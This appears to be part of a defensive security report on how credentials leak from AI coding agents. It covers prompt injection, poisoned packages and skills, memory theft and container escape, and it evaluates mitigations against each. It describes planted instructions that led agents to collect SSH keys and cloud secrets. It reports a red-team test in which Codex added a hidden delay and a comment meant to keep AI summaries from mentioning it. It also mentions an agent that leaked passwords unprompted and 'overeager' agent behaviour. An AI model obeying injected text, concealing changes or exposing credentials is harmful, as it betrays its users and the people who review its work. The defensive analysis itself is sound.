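Many operators start by telling the model to keep its credentials secret. Such instructions may reduce careless disclosure, but like the role labels in the prompt, they only guide the model. The Gemini workflow labelled outside text as untrusted, but the agent still disclosed the key.

Ignore files have a different weakness: they name particular files, but credentials are often stored in several places. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the machine's variables instead and leaked working passwords, without any attacker being involved. Even if the repository agent were told by its operator to ignore the .env file, it could still come across the database password in a log or in the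 output of a failed test. A file boundary enforced by the operating system is stronger because it applies to every command, but it too has to cover every copy of the credential.

Approval prompts let a person block an action before the model takes it. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them, an effect called approval fatigue. Most commands are harmless, so the 93% doesn't prove that users approved anything dangerous, but they do have to notice a dangerous request among many routine ones.

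Anthropic responded by reducing the number of permission prompts. A sandbox that blocks network access by default and allows changes only in the project folder cut them by 84%. The company also built an automatic mode that approves safer actions and catches about 83% of "overeager" behaviour, in which the model does more than the user wanted. The 83% figure doesn't measure resistance to injected instructions.

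Approval also fails when the person can't see what the agent will read, as in the Copilot attack. Fendley and colleagues add that an attacker may change the text after somebody has checked it, so an approval should apply to a fixed copy. The repository agent runs unattended at night, so approval prompts would stop the job or go unanswered.

Output filters search what the agent writes for anything that resembles a credential. They are useful against accidents, such as a script that prints a token in its usual form. They are much weaker against an attacker, who can have the agent alter the credential before writing it out. Okta's token was sent out in an image, which a text filter wouldn't have examined.

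### Probes, canaries and leakage accounting

In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) tested three ways to detect thefts that output filters miss. The first uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers recorded them at the end of the prompt and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise attempts to extract a credential. Because the probe runs before the model writes its reply, altering the credential in the reply doesn't hide the attempt.

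On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt) of 0.998. A search for the credential's exact text scored 0.73. In a broader test, the probe detected 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. At one check per step, that rate would produce about three false alarms in a harmless run of 200 steps, which could be a nuisance for agents.

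The second method plants canary credentials in the prompt. These are fakes that raise an alarm if they appear in the output. Suppose the prompt contains *m* real credentials and *k* canaries, and the attacker takes one at random. The probability of detection is *k*/(*m* + *k*), multiplied by the chance that the detector recognises a leaked canary, which was 99% in the tests. With one real credential and four canaries, the probability is about 79%. This assumes that the attacker can't tell real credentials from canaries. If a label or a tool's settings show which one is real, the attacker can take that one without raising the alarm.

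Leakage accounting, the third method, targets attackers who extract a secret a little at a time. A monitor estimates how many bits of information about the secret each reply reveals and intervenes when the total approaches a limit. The researchers tested it on 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each. With a limit of 10 bits, it detected 90% of them, while a commercial-style safety classifier that evaluated each turn separately detected 12%.

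The estimate for a single turn can't exceed about 4.1 bits, so the monitor needs at least three turns to reach the limit. It can't catch a whole key leaked in one reply, which is how the credentials were leaked in Comment and Control. It also missed leaks in short conversations, and an attacker can reset the count by starting a new session.

Together, the three methods detected 94% of attacks in the broader, single-turn test and raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless prompts. The authors call their results preliminary. They built the multi-turn test themselves, and it was small. The probe also needs access to a model's internals, which customers of most commercial models don't have. The prototype doesn't inspect the arguments of tool calls, which is the most serious gap for agents because those arguments typically contain the credential when an agent leaks it by posting a comment or submitting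 a change.

### What blocks the theft

| Measure | Effect on theft through prompt injection |
|---|---|
| Keeping the credential off any machine or service the agent can read | Blocks theft of that credential |
| File and process boundaries around the credential | Block it if they cover every copy |
| Egress control | Blocks sending to unapproved addresses, but not publishing through an approved service |
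| Letting only project members start the agent | Blocks attacks that a stranger starts, but not hidden text that the agent reads later |
| Model training and injection classifiers | Hinder it; little use when the user pastes in the instruction |
| Approval prompts | Hinder it if somebody reads them; no use in an unattended job |
| Output filters, canaries and probes | Hinder it or raise an alarm |
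| Instructions to keep a secret | Hinder it slightly |
| Ignore files | No effect on copies elsewhere |
| A stronger container or virtual machine with the credential inside | No effect |

A stronger container or virtual machine doesn't help, because the credential is inside it with the agent, as it was in Anthropic's original hosted service.

The easiest improvement for the repository agent is to use the checkout setting that keeps the GitHub token out of the project folder. The operator can also block the agent's commands from reaching the metadata service and run the tests against a database that contains nothing of value. The model key is harder to protect, because the harness needs it throughout the run and uses the same user account as the agent's commands.

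## Theft through malicious packages, skills and tool servers

A malicious package can steal credentials without influencing the model, whereas prompt injection fails if the model ignores the attacker's text. The operating system decides which files a process may open based on the user account it runs under, regardless of who wrote the code. Any package that the repository agent installs can therefore get all four credentials in the agent's job.

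Malicious code in a package can run before anybody uses the package. Some package managers run a package's scripts while installing it. Python also lets packages adjust where it looks for code through files ending in .pth. Each time the interpreter (the program that runs Python code) starts, it reads any such file in the folder of installed packages and runs certain lines in it. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) describes a credential stealer that used this mechanism in LiteLLM, a package for calling language models.

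Programmers also install packages without reading them, but the repository agent installs new versions every night with nobody watching, then runs them in its tests. An agent may also make up a plausible package name. If an attacker has registered that name, the installation succeeds and no error message reveals the mistake. Agents also load skills and tool servers, which can supply instructions for the model as well as code that runs on the machine.

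### The agent-framework compromise

On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. The package installs Microsoft's toolkit for building agents and gets almost 200,000 downloads a month. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) analyses the malicious versions for the security company Wiz.

The attacker uploaded version 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC. PyPI quarantined it 31 minutes later, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). The attacker uploaded 1.26.2 within another two minutes, and PyPI removed it after about eight minutes. The first quarantine evidently left the attacker able to publish, and nobody has publicly explained how the attacker gained that ability.

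Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, says that the malicious code was in the published packages but not in the project's repository. Reviewing the source code on GitHub would not have revealed it. Both versions still used the genuine core of the framework, so applications kept working normally.

The malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the framework. It searched the places that an inventory of credentials would list:

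| Where the code looked | What it could have taken from the repository agent |
|---|---|
| Environment variables with names containing words such as KEY, TOKEN or SECRET | The model API key |
| The environments of up to 300 other processes | The model API key, even if the operator had removed it from the environment of the tests |
| Up to 60 credential files, including .env files in certain folders | The database password, if the project is in one of those folders |
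| Azure's metadata service | Credentials for the cloud role, if the machine runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud |

The GitHub token might not have been stolen, because Read doesn't list git's configuration in the project folder among the places searched. But the second version also searched the temporary folder of GitHub's runners, where the newer checkout step puts the token. Moving a credential to a less obvious folder protects it only until an attacker learns to look there.

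The code also requested new credentials. On Azure, it requested tokens from the metadata service for 12 services, including cloud storage and the vault where companies keep secrets. In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build system, it requested the signed identity statement that a job can exchange for cloud access. Version 1.26.2 added the same request for GitHub Actions.

Nobody has confirmed that any of these requests produced a token. The security company JFrog found that the Azure DevOps request was malformed and would have failed, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). The build job's access token could still have leaked if the job kept it in an environment variable.

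Because of these requests, replacing stored passwords and keys was not enough. StepSecurity, one of the companies that caught the attack, warned that changing stored secrets doesn't cancel identity tokens the cloud has already issued (Help Net Security, *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*, 2026). Affected companies therefore also had to check what their machines and build jobs were allowed to request. If they left the malicious code in place, it could request new tokens and collect the replacement keys the next time Python started.

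Taylor therefore tells affected users to replace every credential the environment could access and rebuild from a clean image. Installing an older version over the malicious one isn't enough. Uninstalling the package can cause another theft, because Python's usual uninstall command starts Python, which runs the malicious code again.

The attack was probably small. TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads from the package's average traffic, although that average, 287 an hour, would give about 190 over the 39 minutes that the two versions were available. The attacker collected the data through a free web service that stores a limited number of requests, and Read found that the service had captured at most 50. One machine could have sent several of these, since the code ran at every start. But a single request from a build machine could contain working cloud, build-system and registry credentials.

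### Malicious code that uses the agent

In August 2025, an attacker published eight malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building and testing software, on npm. They contained a script that prompted AI command-line tools on the victim's machine, such as Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, to search for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, .env files and cryptocurrency wallets. StepSecurity called the attack the first known case of malware using developers' AI tools in this way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*.

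The script already had the user's permissions, so it could have opened the files itself. An agent can also recognise credentials in places the attacker didn't anticipate, as the ARTEX agent did in GitGuardian's test, but the model may refuse to help.

The script then created a public repository under the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded the stolen data there. As in Comment and Control, the attacker needed no server, and a rule that allowed traffic to GitHub would have let the data through. The versions were available for five hours and 20 minutes. Afterwards, attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to make companies' private repositories public and copy them to other compromised accounts, so making the originals private again didn't remove the copies.

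A malicious package can also write instructions for an agent to read later. Codex and similar coding agents read a file called AGENTS.md, where programmers describe a project's conventions, and treat its contents as trusted. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses. The team wrote a library that overwrote AGENTS.md when it ran in Codex's environment. When the researchers asked Codex to change the greeting in a small program, it followed the planted instructions and added a five-minute delay. It also added a comment intended to keep AI tools from mentioning the delay in their summaries of the change.

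OpenAI replied that this doesn't significantly increase the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. That is fair for credentials inside the sandbox, which the library could read without the agent's help, but less convincing for credentials elsewhere. The agent in the test had no internet access, but a coding agent's proposed changes leave the sandbox anyway. In the repository agent's case, a hostile change could reach the package-publishing token if a programmer approved it. NVIDIA's test showed control over the agent's changes, but NVIDIA didn't try to steal a credential.

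NVIDIA recommends protecting the instruction file and watching it for unexpected changes. The repository agent's operator could make the file read-only for the tests and the packages they load, since neither has a reason to edit it.

Settings files need similar protection because some of them contain commands. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that worked before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, Claude Code ran a command from a downloaded repository's settings file at start-up, before showing its trust prompt. Claude Code now reads a project's settings only after the user accepts that prompt. When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to answer the prompt, so the operator has to decide beforehand which settings the agent may load.

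### Malicious skills

Chen and colleagues found 83 malicious skills among the 17,022 they sampled, or about 0.5%. Many agent programs run skills directly on the user's machine, where a skill can read whatever the agent's process can read, without separate permission for each credential. One skill advertised weather forecasts, but its script read the user's credential file and sent it to the attacker.

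A reviewer would have found nothing suspicious in that skill's description, and might not have known from the script alone that the skill had no need for credentials. The researchers had to analyse both the text and the code for 76.3% of the 520 leaking skills, which included careless and malicious ones, whereas ordinary code scanners examine only the code.

The paper describes all 83 malicious skills as designed to steal credentials but classifies only 16 under credential compromise. Its categories overlap, and it puts 55 skills under back doors and similar tools, which let an attacker run commands on the machine and so take credentials later. The 0.5% figure may be too low, because an attacker can disguise code to avoid the researchers' keyword search. One malicious program had spread to 330 files in 70 repositories under 15 skill names, so a search by name would have missed many copies.

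A skill can also become malicious after people have installed it. Security researchers at Zenity Labs found a campaign on skills.sh, a public skill registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers published copies of existing skills under similar names and kept the copies harmless until they had many installs. The attackers then added instructions for agents to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials, database credentials and other secrets, and send them to the attackers.

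One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. This is not the number of victims, because it counts installations rather than unique users and may include installations from before the skills became malicious. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity had identified, but users still have to delete their own copies.

These instructions, unlike the agent-framework code, worked only if the model followed them. But because someone who installs a skill wants the agent to follow it, a classifier that looks for conflicts with the user's wishes has less to detect. The same was true of the prompt that the Anthropic employee pasted in.

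### Tool servers that change after approval

A user can keep a reviewed copy of a skill and refuse updates. Anthropic notes that users can also read the code of a local tool server, a program that runs on their own machine, and keep it at a fixed version. However, a local server may run outside the agent's sandbox. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, the agent's code runs in a virtual machine, but local MCP servers run directly on the user's computer. Anthropic moved them there partly because some needed to work with other programs on it. The virtual machine therefore can't contain a malicious local server, and Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which servers to allow.

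A remote tool server runs on somebody else's machine, so it can't open files on the agent's machine. But it receives everything the agent sends it, which may include a token for the service the server connects to. It can also deliver prompt injections in its replies.

Reviewing a remote server at installation doesn't provide lasting protection, because its owner, or an attacker who takes it over, can change the code at any time. The user has no copy of the code to compare or pin, and may see the same address and list of tools after a change. Anthropic keeps reviewing the servers in its own directory, and advises users to treat all others as untrusted and try them first with fake data. A trial may reveal a server that is already malicious, but not one that becomes malicious later, as the copied skills did.

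The operator should therefore give each remote server a token with only the permissions it needs, and check every reply. Even a legitimate server can return malicious text, for example when a GitHub connector loads a project description containing hidden instructions. Anthropic runs tool calls through proxies that can inspect the results before they reach the model, and says a small, fast model can do the inspection.

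### Controls on what the agent installs

Pinning a package makes the package manager install one exact version. A lockfile fixes the versions of all the project's packages, including those that other packages depend on. Either would have kept the malicious agent-framework versions out of existing projects. Taylor says the people at risk were those who had installed or built without such controls, or had merged an automated update. But the repository agent's job is to change the pins, and it runs the new versions in its tests before any programmer sees the proposed change.

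A waiting period suits this agent better. The operator sets the package manager to ignore versions published within, say, the last three days. Even a one-day wait would have avoided the malicious versions of agent-framework and Nx. The setting has to be outside the agent's control, since the model might not follow an instruction to avoid new versions. A waiting period also delays security fixes, so the operator needs a way to approve urgent ones. The waiting period works only if somebody else discovers the malicious code before it ends.

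An internal mirror is a company's own copy of a package registry. If it contains only approved packages, an agent that requests an invented package name gets an error instead of an attacker's code. Some mirrors automatically copy whatever users request from the public registry. These can keep supplying a malicious version after the public registry has removed it, so Taylor tells affected users to check their mirrors and caches.

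Disabling install scripts stops code that runs only during installation, though some legitimate packages need these scripts to work. It would probably not have stopped the agent-framework attack, because the attacker published version 1.26.1 only as a wheel, a ready-built package that Python's installer unpacks without running install scripts. The malicious code ran when Python next started.

### Limits on what installed code can reach

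Some operators install packages in a separate stage that has no access to secrets, which protects credentials from install scripts. But if a later stage has the secrets and uses the same installed packages, malicious code in a start-up file or an imported package can steal them.

The tests therefore need the same restrictions as the installation. The repository agent's operator could run both in a separate container that has the project's code and the database password, but not the model key or the GitHub token. The container should also be unable to contact the metadata service. The only credential a malicious package could steal would then be the password to a test database. If the harness is written in Python, it also needs its own package folder, because a start-up file in a shared folder would run inside the harness's environment.

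Egress control would have stopped the data stolen through agent-framework from being delivered, because the code sent everything to one address and had no alternative. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, told Help Net Security that if companies combined egress control with approved mirrors, disposable builds and credentials that expire within an hour, a compromised package would have very little to steal and nowhere to send it. He is too optimistic about egress control, because the Nx script sent its data through GitHub. The metadata service also needs its own rule, because requests to it don't leave the cloud machine in the ordinary way and may bypass the proxy.

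A disposable environment, which the operator deletes after each job, gets rid of malicious code that would survive removing a package. StepSecurity found that a compromised version of mrmustard, another Python package, installed three mechanisms to keep itself running. But deleting the environment doesn't undo a theft, and a saved cache or image can bring the malicious code back in the next job.

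For code that the agent installs on its own machine, the measures have these effects:

| Measure | Effect on theft |
|---|---|
| Installing and testing packages where there are no credentials | Blocks it, if the code can't request new credentials either |
| Blocking access to the metadata service | Blocks theft of the cloud role's credentials from that service |
| Waiting periods and mirrors of approved versions | Block it if somebody finds the malicious code before the wait or approval ends |
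| Pinned versions and lockfiles | Block new malicious versions until the next update |
| Egress control | Blocks sending to unapproved addresses, but not through an approved service |
| Disabling install scripts | Hinders it; no effect on code that runs later |
| Reviewing a skill or tool server at installation | Hinders it; no effect on later changes |
| Disposable environments | Hinder repeated theft, but not the first one |
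| Model training and injection classifiers | No effect on a package's own code; may hinder instructions in a skill |
| A stronger container or virtual machine with the credentials inside | No effect |

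## Theft from process memory, crash dumps and snapshots

An operator can remove a credential from every file and environment variable the agent can read, but the program that uses the credential still has it in memory. Since March 2025, several attackers have stolen credentials from process memory on build systems.

### Why credentials stay in memory

The harness holds the API key in memory as plain text because it has to write each request to the model in readable form before encrypting it for the network. The key normally stays there for the whole run because every request needs it. Even a program that has finished with a credential may leave copies behind, since freed memory keeps its old contents until something overwrites it, and languages such as Python and JavaScript give programmers no reliable way to erase text from memory.

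Four kinds of reader may be able to get at that memory:

- Code in the same process can read all of it. If the harness loads a malicious plug-in, the operating system can't tell the plug-in from the harness.
- Other processes under the same user account can often read it, because debuggers need to. Many Linux systems only let an ordinary process inspect the processes it started, which keeps the agent's commands out of the harness's memory. But this rule doesn't cover the file that shows a process's starting environment, so a key in an environment variable may still be readable.
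- An administrator can normally read the memory of any process on the machine.
- The host can read the memory of the containers and ordinary virtual machines that run on it.

### The tj-actions compromise

In March 2025, attackers compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a reusable GitHub component, or "action", that lists which files a proposed change affects. Projects usually refer to an action by a version tag, which its owner can move to different code. The attackers moved several existing tags to a malicious version, so projects ran it without changing anything themselves.

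The malicious code read the memory of Runner Worker, the process that carries out a build job on GitHub, and printed the secrets it found there to the job's log, according to GitHub's advisory, republished in the public vulnerability database OSV as *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025). StepSecurity's *Triaging Runner.Worker Memory Read* explains that the secrets were in memory because GitHub decrypts them into that process while the job runs. A hostile step could therefore get secrets meant for other steps.

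Anyone could read the logs of public projects, so the attackers didn't need a server to receive the data. The code also encoded the secrets before printing them, which can get them past the filter that blanks out secrets in logs.

The advisory's figure of more than 23,000 affected repositories is the number that used the action. A repository leaked secrets only if it ran the malicious version on 14 or 15 March, and only people with access to a private repository could see its log. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the American government's cybersecurity agency, lists access keys, GitHub tokens, npm tokens and private RSA keys among the secrets at risk. The maintainers fixed the action in version 46.0.1.

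StepSecurity noticed the attack because build jobs were contacting an unexpected address, from which the malicious code downloaded its memory-reading script. Egress control that blocked this address would have stopped the download, but not an attacker who included the script in the action itself, because the secrets left through the build log.

### Repeats in 2026

The GitHub action trivy-action runs the security scanner Trivy in build jobs. On 19 March 2026, an attacker pointed 76 of its 77 version tags to malicious code. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's developer Aqua Security, says that this code took secrets from the runner's memory on machines hosted by GitHub, but on companies' own machines it searched more than 50 file locations instead. The code then ran the real scan, so users saw the output they expected.

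The code sent the data to an address resembling Aqua's. If that failed and it had a suitable GitHub token, it published the data in a new repository under the victim's account. Egress control would have blocked the first channel but probably not the second, as with the Nx attack.

Pinning an action to a full commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code, protects a project from moved tags unless the pinned action itself refers to another action by tag. GCVE's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), a copy of the Trivy advisory, warns that versions of trivy-action from before 9 April 2025 referred to setup-trivy by tag. A project pinned to one of those versions would have run a safe copy of trivy-action that could fetch a malicious copy of setup-trivy.

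According to the advisory, the attacker likely got in because Trivy's maintainers took several days to replace their credentials after an earlier break-in. During that time, the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new ones.

Attackers compromised TanStack, a collection of JavaScript packages, even though its release job had no long-lived publishing token to steal. The job used a signed identity token that GitHub issues on request and npm exchanges for permission to publish. On 11 May 2026, the attackers took this token from the runner's memory and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes, according to the vulnerability entry that Rapid7 reproduces. TanStack's own report, as summarised by Appwrite, compares the technique to the tj-actions attack.

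The attackers had first put malicious code in a cache, a store of files that build jobs reuse. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes how a pull request from an outsider's copy of the project ran a job that could write to this cache. Eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change, and the release job loaded the malicious code. The repository agent's project could be attacked the same way if its release job reuses a cache that the agent's job can write to. Replacing the package-publishing token with a temporary identity would not help once hostile code was running in the release job.

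Akamai also found that the malware erases the user's home directory if somebody revokes the stolen token. Defenders should therefore disable the malware before revoking the token.

Attackers later used the same method on actions-cool/issues-helper, an action for managing issues. They moved all its tags to code that read the runner's memory and sent the secrets it found there to a server (The Hacker News, *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials*, 2026). Only projects pinned to the full hash of a good commit were unaffected.

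### Servers that return stray memory

An attacker can sometimes read a program's memory without running code on its machine. If a file or request contains a false length and the server doesn't check it, the server may read past the end of the data and include the memory that follows in its output.

Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, had a flaw that could leak data from its memory. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), published in May, versions before 0.17.1 didn't properly check a model file's actual length against its stated length. While converting a malformed file, the server could copy other parts of its memory into the result. These could include environment variables, API keys, standing instructions and other users' conversations.

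The attacker didn't need a password, and could send out the result using Ollama's own function for publishing models. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine, but many operators open it to the network. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026), the flaw probably affects more than 300,000 servers, which is an estimate of how many are exposed rather than how many had data stolen.

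Version 0.17.1 fixes the flaw. Operators who had exposed an older version should also replace any credentials it had in memory, since updating doesn't secure credentials that have already leaked. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notes that exposing the server to the internet significantly increases the risk. Operators can limit the damage from similar flaws by starting a model server with only the credentials it needs.

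The repository agent uses a hosted model, so this flaw doesn't affect it. But a credential broker is also a server that handles requests from untrusted code. A similar bug there could expose every credential the broker holds, even if the broker runs on a separate machine.

### Crash dumps and the Storm-0558 investigation

When a program crashes, the operating system can save a copy of its memory, called a crash dump, for programmers to examine. The dump may contain any credential the program was using. It is an ordinary file that people copy to other machines or send to a software company, so it can reach people who could not have inspected the running program.

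The best-known example of theft from a crash dump is uncertain. In 2023, Microsoft found that Storm-0558, a China-based hacking group, had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge access tokens for email accounts. That September, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traced the theft to a crash dump from April 2021. Microsoft's software should have kept the key out of the dump, but a timing error let it in. Employees then moved the dump from an isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where a credential scan also missed the key. The group later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment.

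Microsoft called theft from a crash dump the most probable explanation, but no longer had the logs that could have confirmed it. In a March 2024 correction, it said it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It also said that the timing error had affected whether the dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key could be in it. Microsoft still believed that mistakes by its staff had let the key leave that environment and that the group had reached it through the engineer's account.

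The surest protection is to disable dumps for programs that hold credentials, such as the harness and the broker, although this makes crashes harder to investigate. Some operators instead use software to remove secrets from dumps before anybody sees them. This is weaker because the software has to recognise every secret, and Microsoft acknowledged in its correction that its credential scanners had limitations. Operators who need dumps should treat them as secrets. Microsoft now prohibits moving dumps out of its production environment.

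### Swap and snapshots

When a machine runs short of memory, the operating system may move some of what is in memory to an area of the disk called swap. A credential can remain there after the program that used it has ended. Operators can turn swap off or encrypt it, and a program can ask the system to keep particular parts of its memory out of swap. Encryption protects the credential if someone steals or copies the disk, but not from an administrator of the running machine, who can read the decrypted contents.

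A snapshot saves the state of a virtual machine so that the operator can restore it later. A full snapshot includes the machine's memory. A disk-only snapshot includes any swap stored on the disk, which can hold data from memory. Operators of agent sandboxes often save a full snapshot of one running virtual machine and create new sandboxes from it, because this is faster. If the first machine had already loaded a credential, every new sandbox starts with that credential in its memory, and anyone who obtains the snapshot file also obtains the credential.

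The operator can keep credentials out of a snapshot by taking it before any secret enters the machine and supplying credentials separately to each restored copy. Deleting a key just before the snapshot is less reliable, because copies may remain in freed memory. Taking the first snapshot early doesn't protect later ones, such as a snapshot that saves a paused agent mid-task. The operator has to protect those as carefully as the credentials themselves, or keep the credentials on another machine.

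### Restricting access to a process

Running the agent's commands under a different user account from the harness stops them from reading the harness's memory or starting environment, as long as they can't get administrator rights. According to Aqua, GitHub's own Linux runners give every job these rights without a password, so separate accounts would not have stopped the theft from Trivy's users there. The repository agent runs on machines that the company rents itself, where the operator can withhold administrator rights.

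Containers normally add a process namespace, a separate list of processes that hides those outside the container. Code in the container therefore cannot refer to the harness's process or inspect it. Some operators share one list between containers to make debugging easier, which removes this protection.

GitHub's design for agents on its automation service puts the credential for the model in one container, the credentials for tool servers in another, and the agent in a third, all on the same virtual machine. GitHub says that this separation holds even if an attacker runs arbitrary code inside the agent's container. But the separation depends on the kernel the containers share, so a container escape could defeat it.

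On Linux, an administrator can also limit process inspection to a process's own children or turn it off altogether. A program can block inspection by other processes of the same user, which also prevents ordinary crash dumps and blocks access to the file that holds its starting environment. These settings are useful when the harness and the agent's commands have to share an account, but they can interfere with debuggers, and an attacker with administrator rights can usually get round them.

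StepSecurity sells a monitor that detects when a program reads the runner's memory and can end the job automatically. The company reports very few false alarms, mostly from debuggers and similar tools, because ordinary build jobs have little reason to read that memory. But the attacker may already have the secrets when the alarm comes, so StepSecurity advises replacing every credential the job could use.

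### Moving the credential to another machine

A broker in a separate virtual machine gives stronger protection. The agent's code can't read the broker's memory, even with administrator rights on its own machine, because the two machines run separate kernels. To read that memory, an attacker would have to break into the broker or take over the host it runs on.

Kenney and colleagues tested their company's credential vault, which works in a similar way. A program in the sandbox prepared a request to GitHub without a credential, and GitHub accepted it, so the vault must have added one where the program couldn't see it. The researchers also found no credential in the sandbox's environment or the files they checked. They didn't examine crash dumps, snapshots or the memory of other processes, so their results can't rule out theft from those.

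Some keys can be kept out of a program's memory. A hardware security module is a device that stores a private key and signs data on request without releasing the key, and cloud companies offer signing services that work the same way. A memory dump from a program that uses either would not contain the private key. Malicious code could still request signatures while it had access to the device or service, but this would be misuse of the key rather than theft.

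This only works for credentials used for signing. It would work for the bug-fixing agent's SSH key, but not for an API key or a password, which some program has to send in full. A program can also use a signature to get another credential, such as a temporary token, that does end up in memory.

### Machines with encrypted memory

Some server processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the host's software can't read it. AMD calls this feature SEV-SNP, and Intel calls its version TDX. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software the virtual machine started with, which a company can check before sending credentials to the machine. This could protect a broker on rented hardware from the cloud provider's administrators. It would not protect the repository agent from a malicious package, because the processor decrypts the memory for code running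 inside the virtual machine.

Researchers with physical access to the server have also broken this encryption. In *Battering RAM* (2025), De Meulemeester and colleagues placed a circuit board costing about $50 between the processor and its memory. The board secretly redirected memory addresses, which defeated SEV-SNP and Intel's older SGX on machines with DDR4 memory.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang and colleagues, 2025) extended such attacks to newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. The memory encryption always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same value. By recording these values, the researchers recovered secret keys from machines using TDX and SEV-SNP, including keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one and receive credentials meant for the protected one.

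Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from the protection they promise. For most companies, a malicious software package is a much more likely threat than somebody opening a server in a data centre. But a company that uses encrypted memory because it distrusts its cloud provider has to consider who has physical access to the hardware.

### The repository agent's memory

Suppose the repository agent's operator runs a broker for requests to the model, GitHub and cloud storage, first as a process on the agent's machine and later on another virtual machine. The table covers the worst case, in which a malicious package gets administrator rights on the agent's machine.

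| Credential | Broker on the agent's machine | Broker on another machine |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Readable in the broker's memory | Not in memory the package can read |
| GitHub token | Readable in the memory of the broker and the build runner | The runner may still hold a token for the job |
| Database password | Readable in the memory of the tests | No change |
| Cloud role | Temporary credentials readable in the broker's memory | Not in memory the package can read, if the operator also removes the role from the agent's machine |
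| Package-publishing token | Not in this job's memory | No change |

The GitHub token is easy to miss because GitHub automatically gives each job one, whether or not the agent uses it. The operator should minimize this token's permissions when moving the agent's GitHub access to the broker. The database password stays because the tests connect to the database directly.

Moving the agent's broker does not protect the publishing token, which is in the memory of the release job's runner while that job runs. The operator still has to keep the agent's job and the release job from sharing machines or files.

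### Effect of each measure

| Measure | Effect on theft from memory |
|---|---|
| A broker in another virtual machine | Blocks reading by code on the agent's machine, but not leaks from the broker itself |
| Keys in hardware or a signing service | Block theft of the signing key; no use for API keys and passwords |
| Separate user accounts | Block it unless the attacker gets administrator rights |
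| Separate process namespaces | Block it unless the attacker escapes the container |
| Disabling crash dumps | Blocks theft from dumps |
| Loading no secrets before a snapshot | Blocks theft from that snapshot |
| Updating a server with a memory flaw | Blocks that flaw, but doesn't undo earlier leaks |
| Encrypted-memory machines | Block reading by the host's software; hinder physical attacks; no effect on code inside the virtual machine |
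| Restrictions on process inspection | Block ordinary processes; hinder an administrator slightly |
| Scrubbing dumps, encrypting swap | Hinder it |
| Monitoring for memory reads | Hinders it or raises an alarm |
| Deleting credential files and environment variables | No effect on copies in memory |
| A stronger container or virtual machine with the credentials inside | No effect |

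## Theft after a container escape

The operator can give the container that runs the tests only the database password and keep the other credentials in programs outside it. This protects those credentials only while the test code stays in the container. Code that escapes as an administrator can read the host's files and the memory of every process on the host, including those in other containers.

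### What a container separates and what it shares

The processes in a container are ordinary processes on the host. The kernel gives them a separate view of the machine and restricts which kernel operations they can use, but they share that kernel with every other program on the host.

A program called a container runtime sets up this separation. Most common container tools use a runtime called runc. They include Docker and Podman, which run containers on a single machine, and Kubernetes, which runs them across many. An escape is possible if the operator has switched off part of the separation, the runtime sets it up wrongly, or the kernel fails to enforce it.

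How much code can steal after escaping a container depends on the user account it has on the host. In a default Docker installation, the container's administrator is also the host's administrator, but with fewer powers, so code that escapes can often take over the whole machine. With a setting called user namespaces, the host treats the container's administrator as an ordinary user.

### Configuration that hands over the host

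Some containers can control the host because an operator configured them that way. Docker can run a container in privileged mode, which removes most of the kernel's restrictions. An operator can also share the host's folders with a container, or give it access to Docker Engine, the background service that starts containers. Anyone who can send commands to Docker Engine can start a new container with access to the host's files, so access to Docker Engine is nearly equivalent to having the host's administrator password.

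Operators usually give an agent's job access to Docker Engine to get a task working. For example, the repository agent's tests need a database, and it is convenient to let the job start one in a container through Docker Engine. It is safer for the build system to start the database before the agent begins, so the agent's code never needs that access.

A software flaw can also grant this control. In August 2025, Docker fixed a flaw in Docker Desktop, its program for developers' own computers, that let a malicious container reach Docker Engine even if the user had not allowed it. The container could then start other containers and access the user's files. Docker's optional Enhanced Container Isolation did not prevent the attack.

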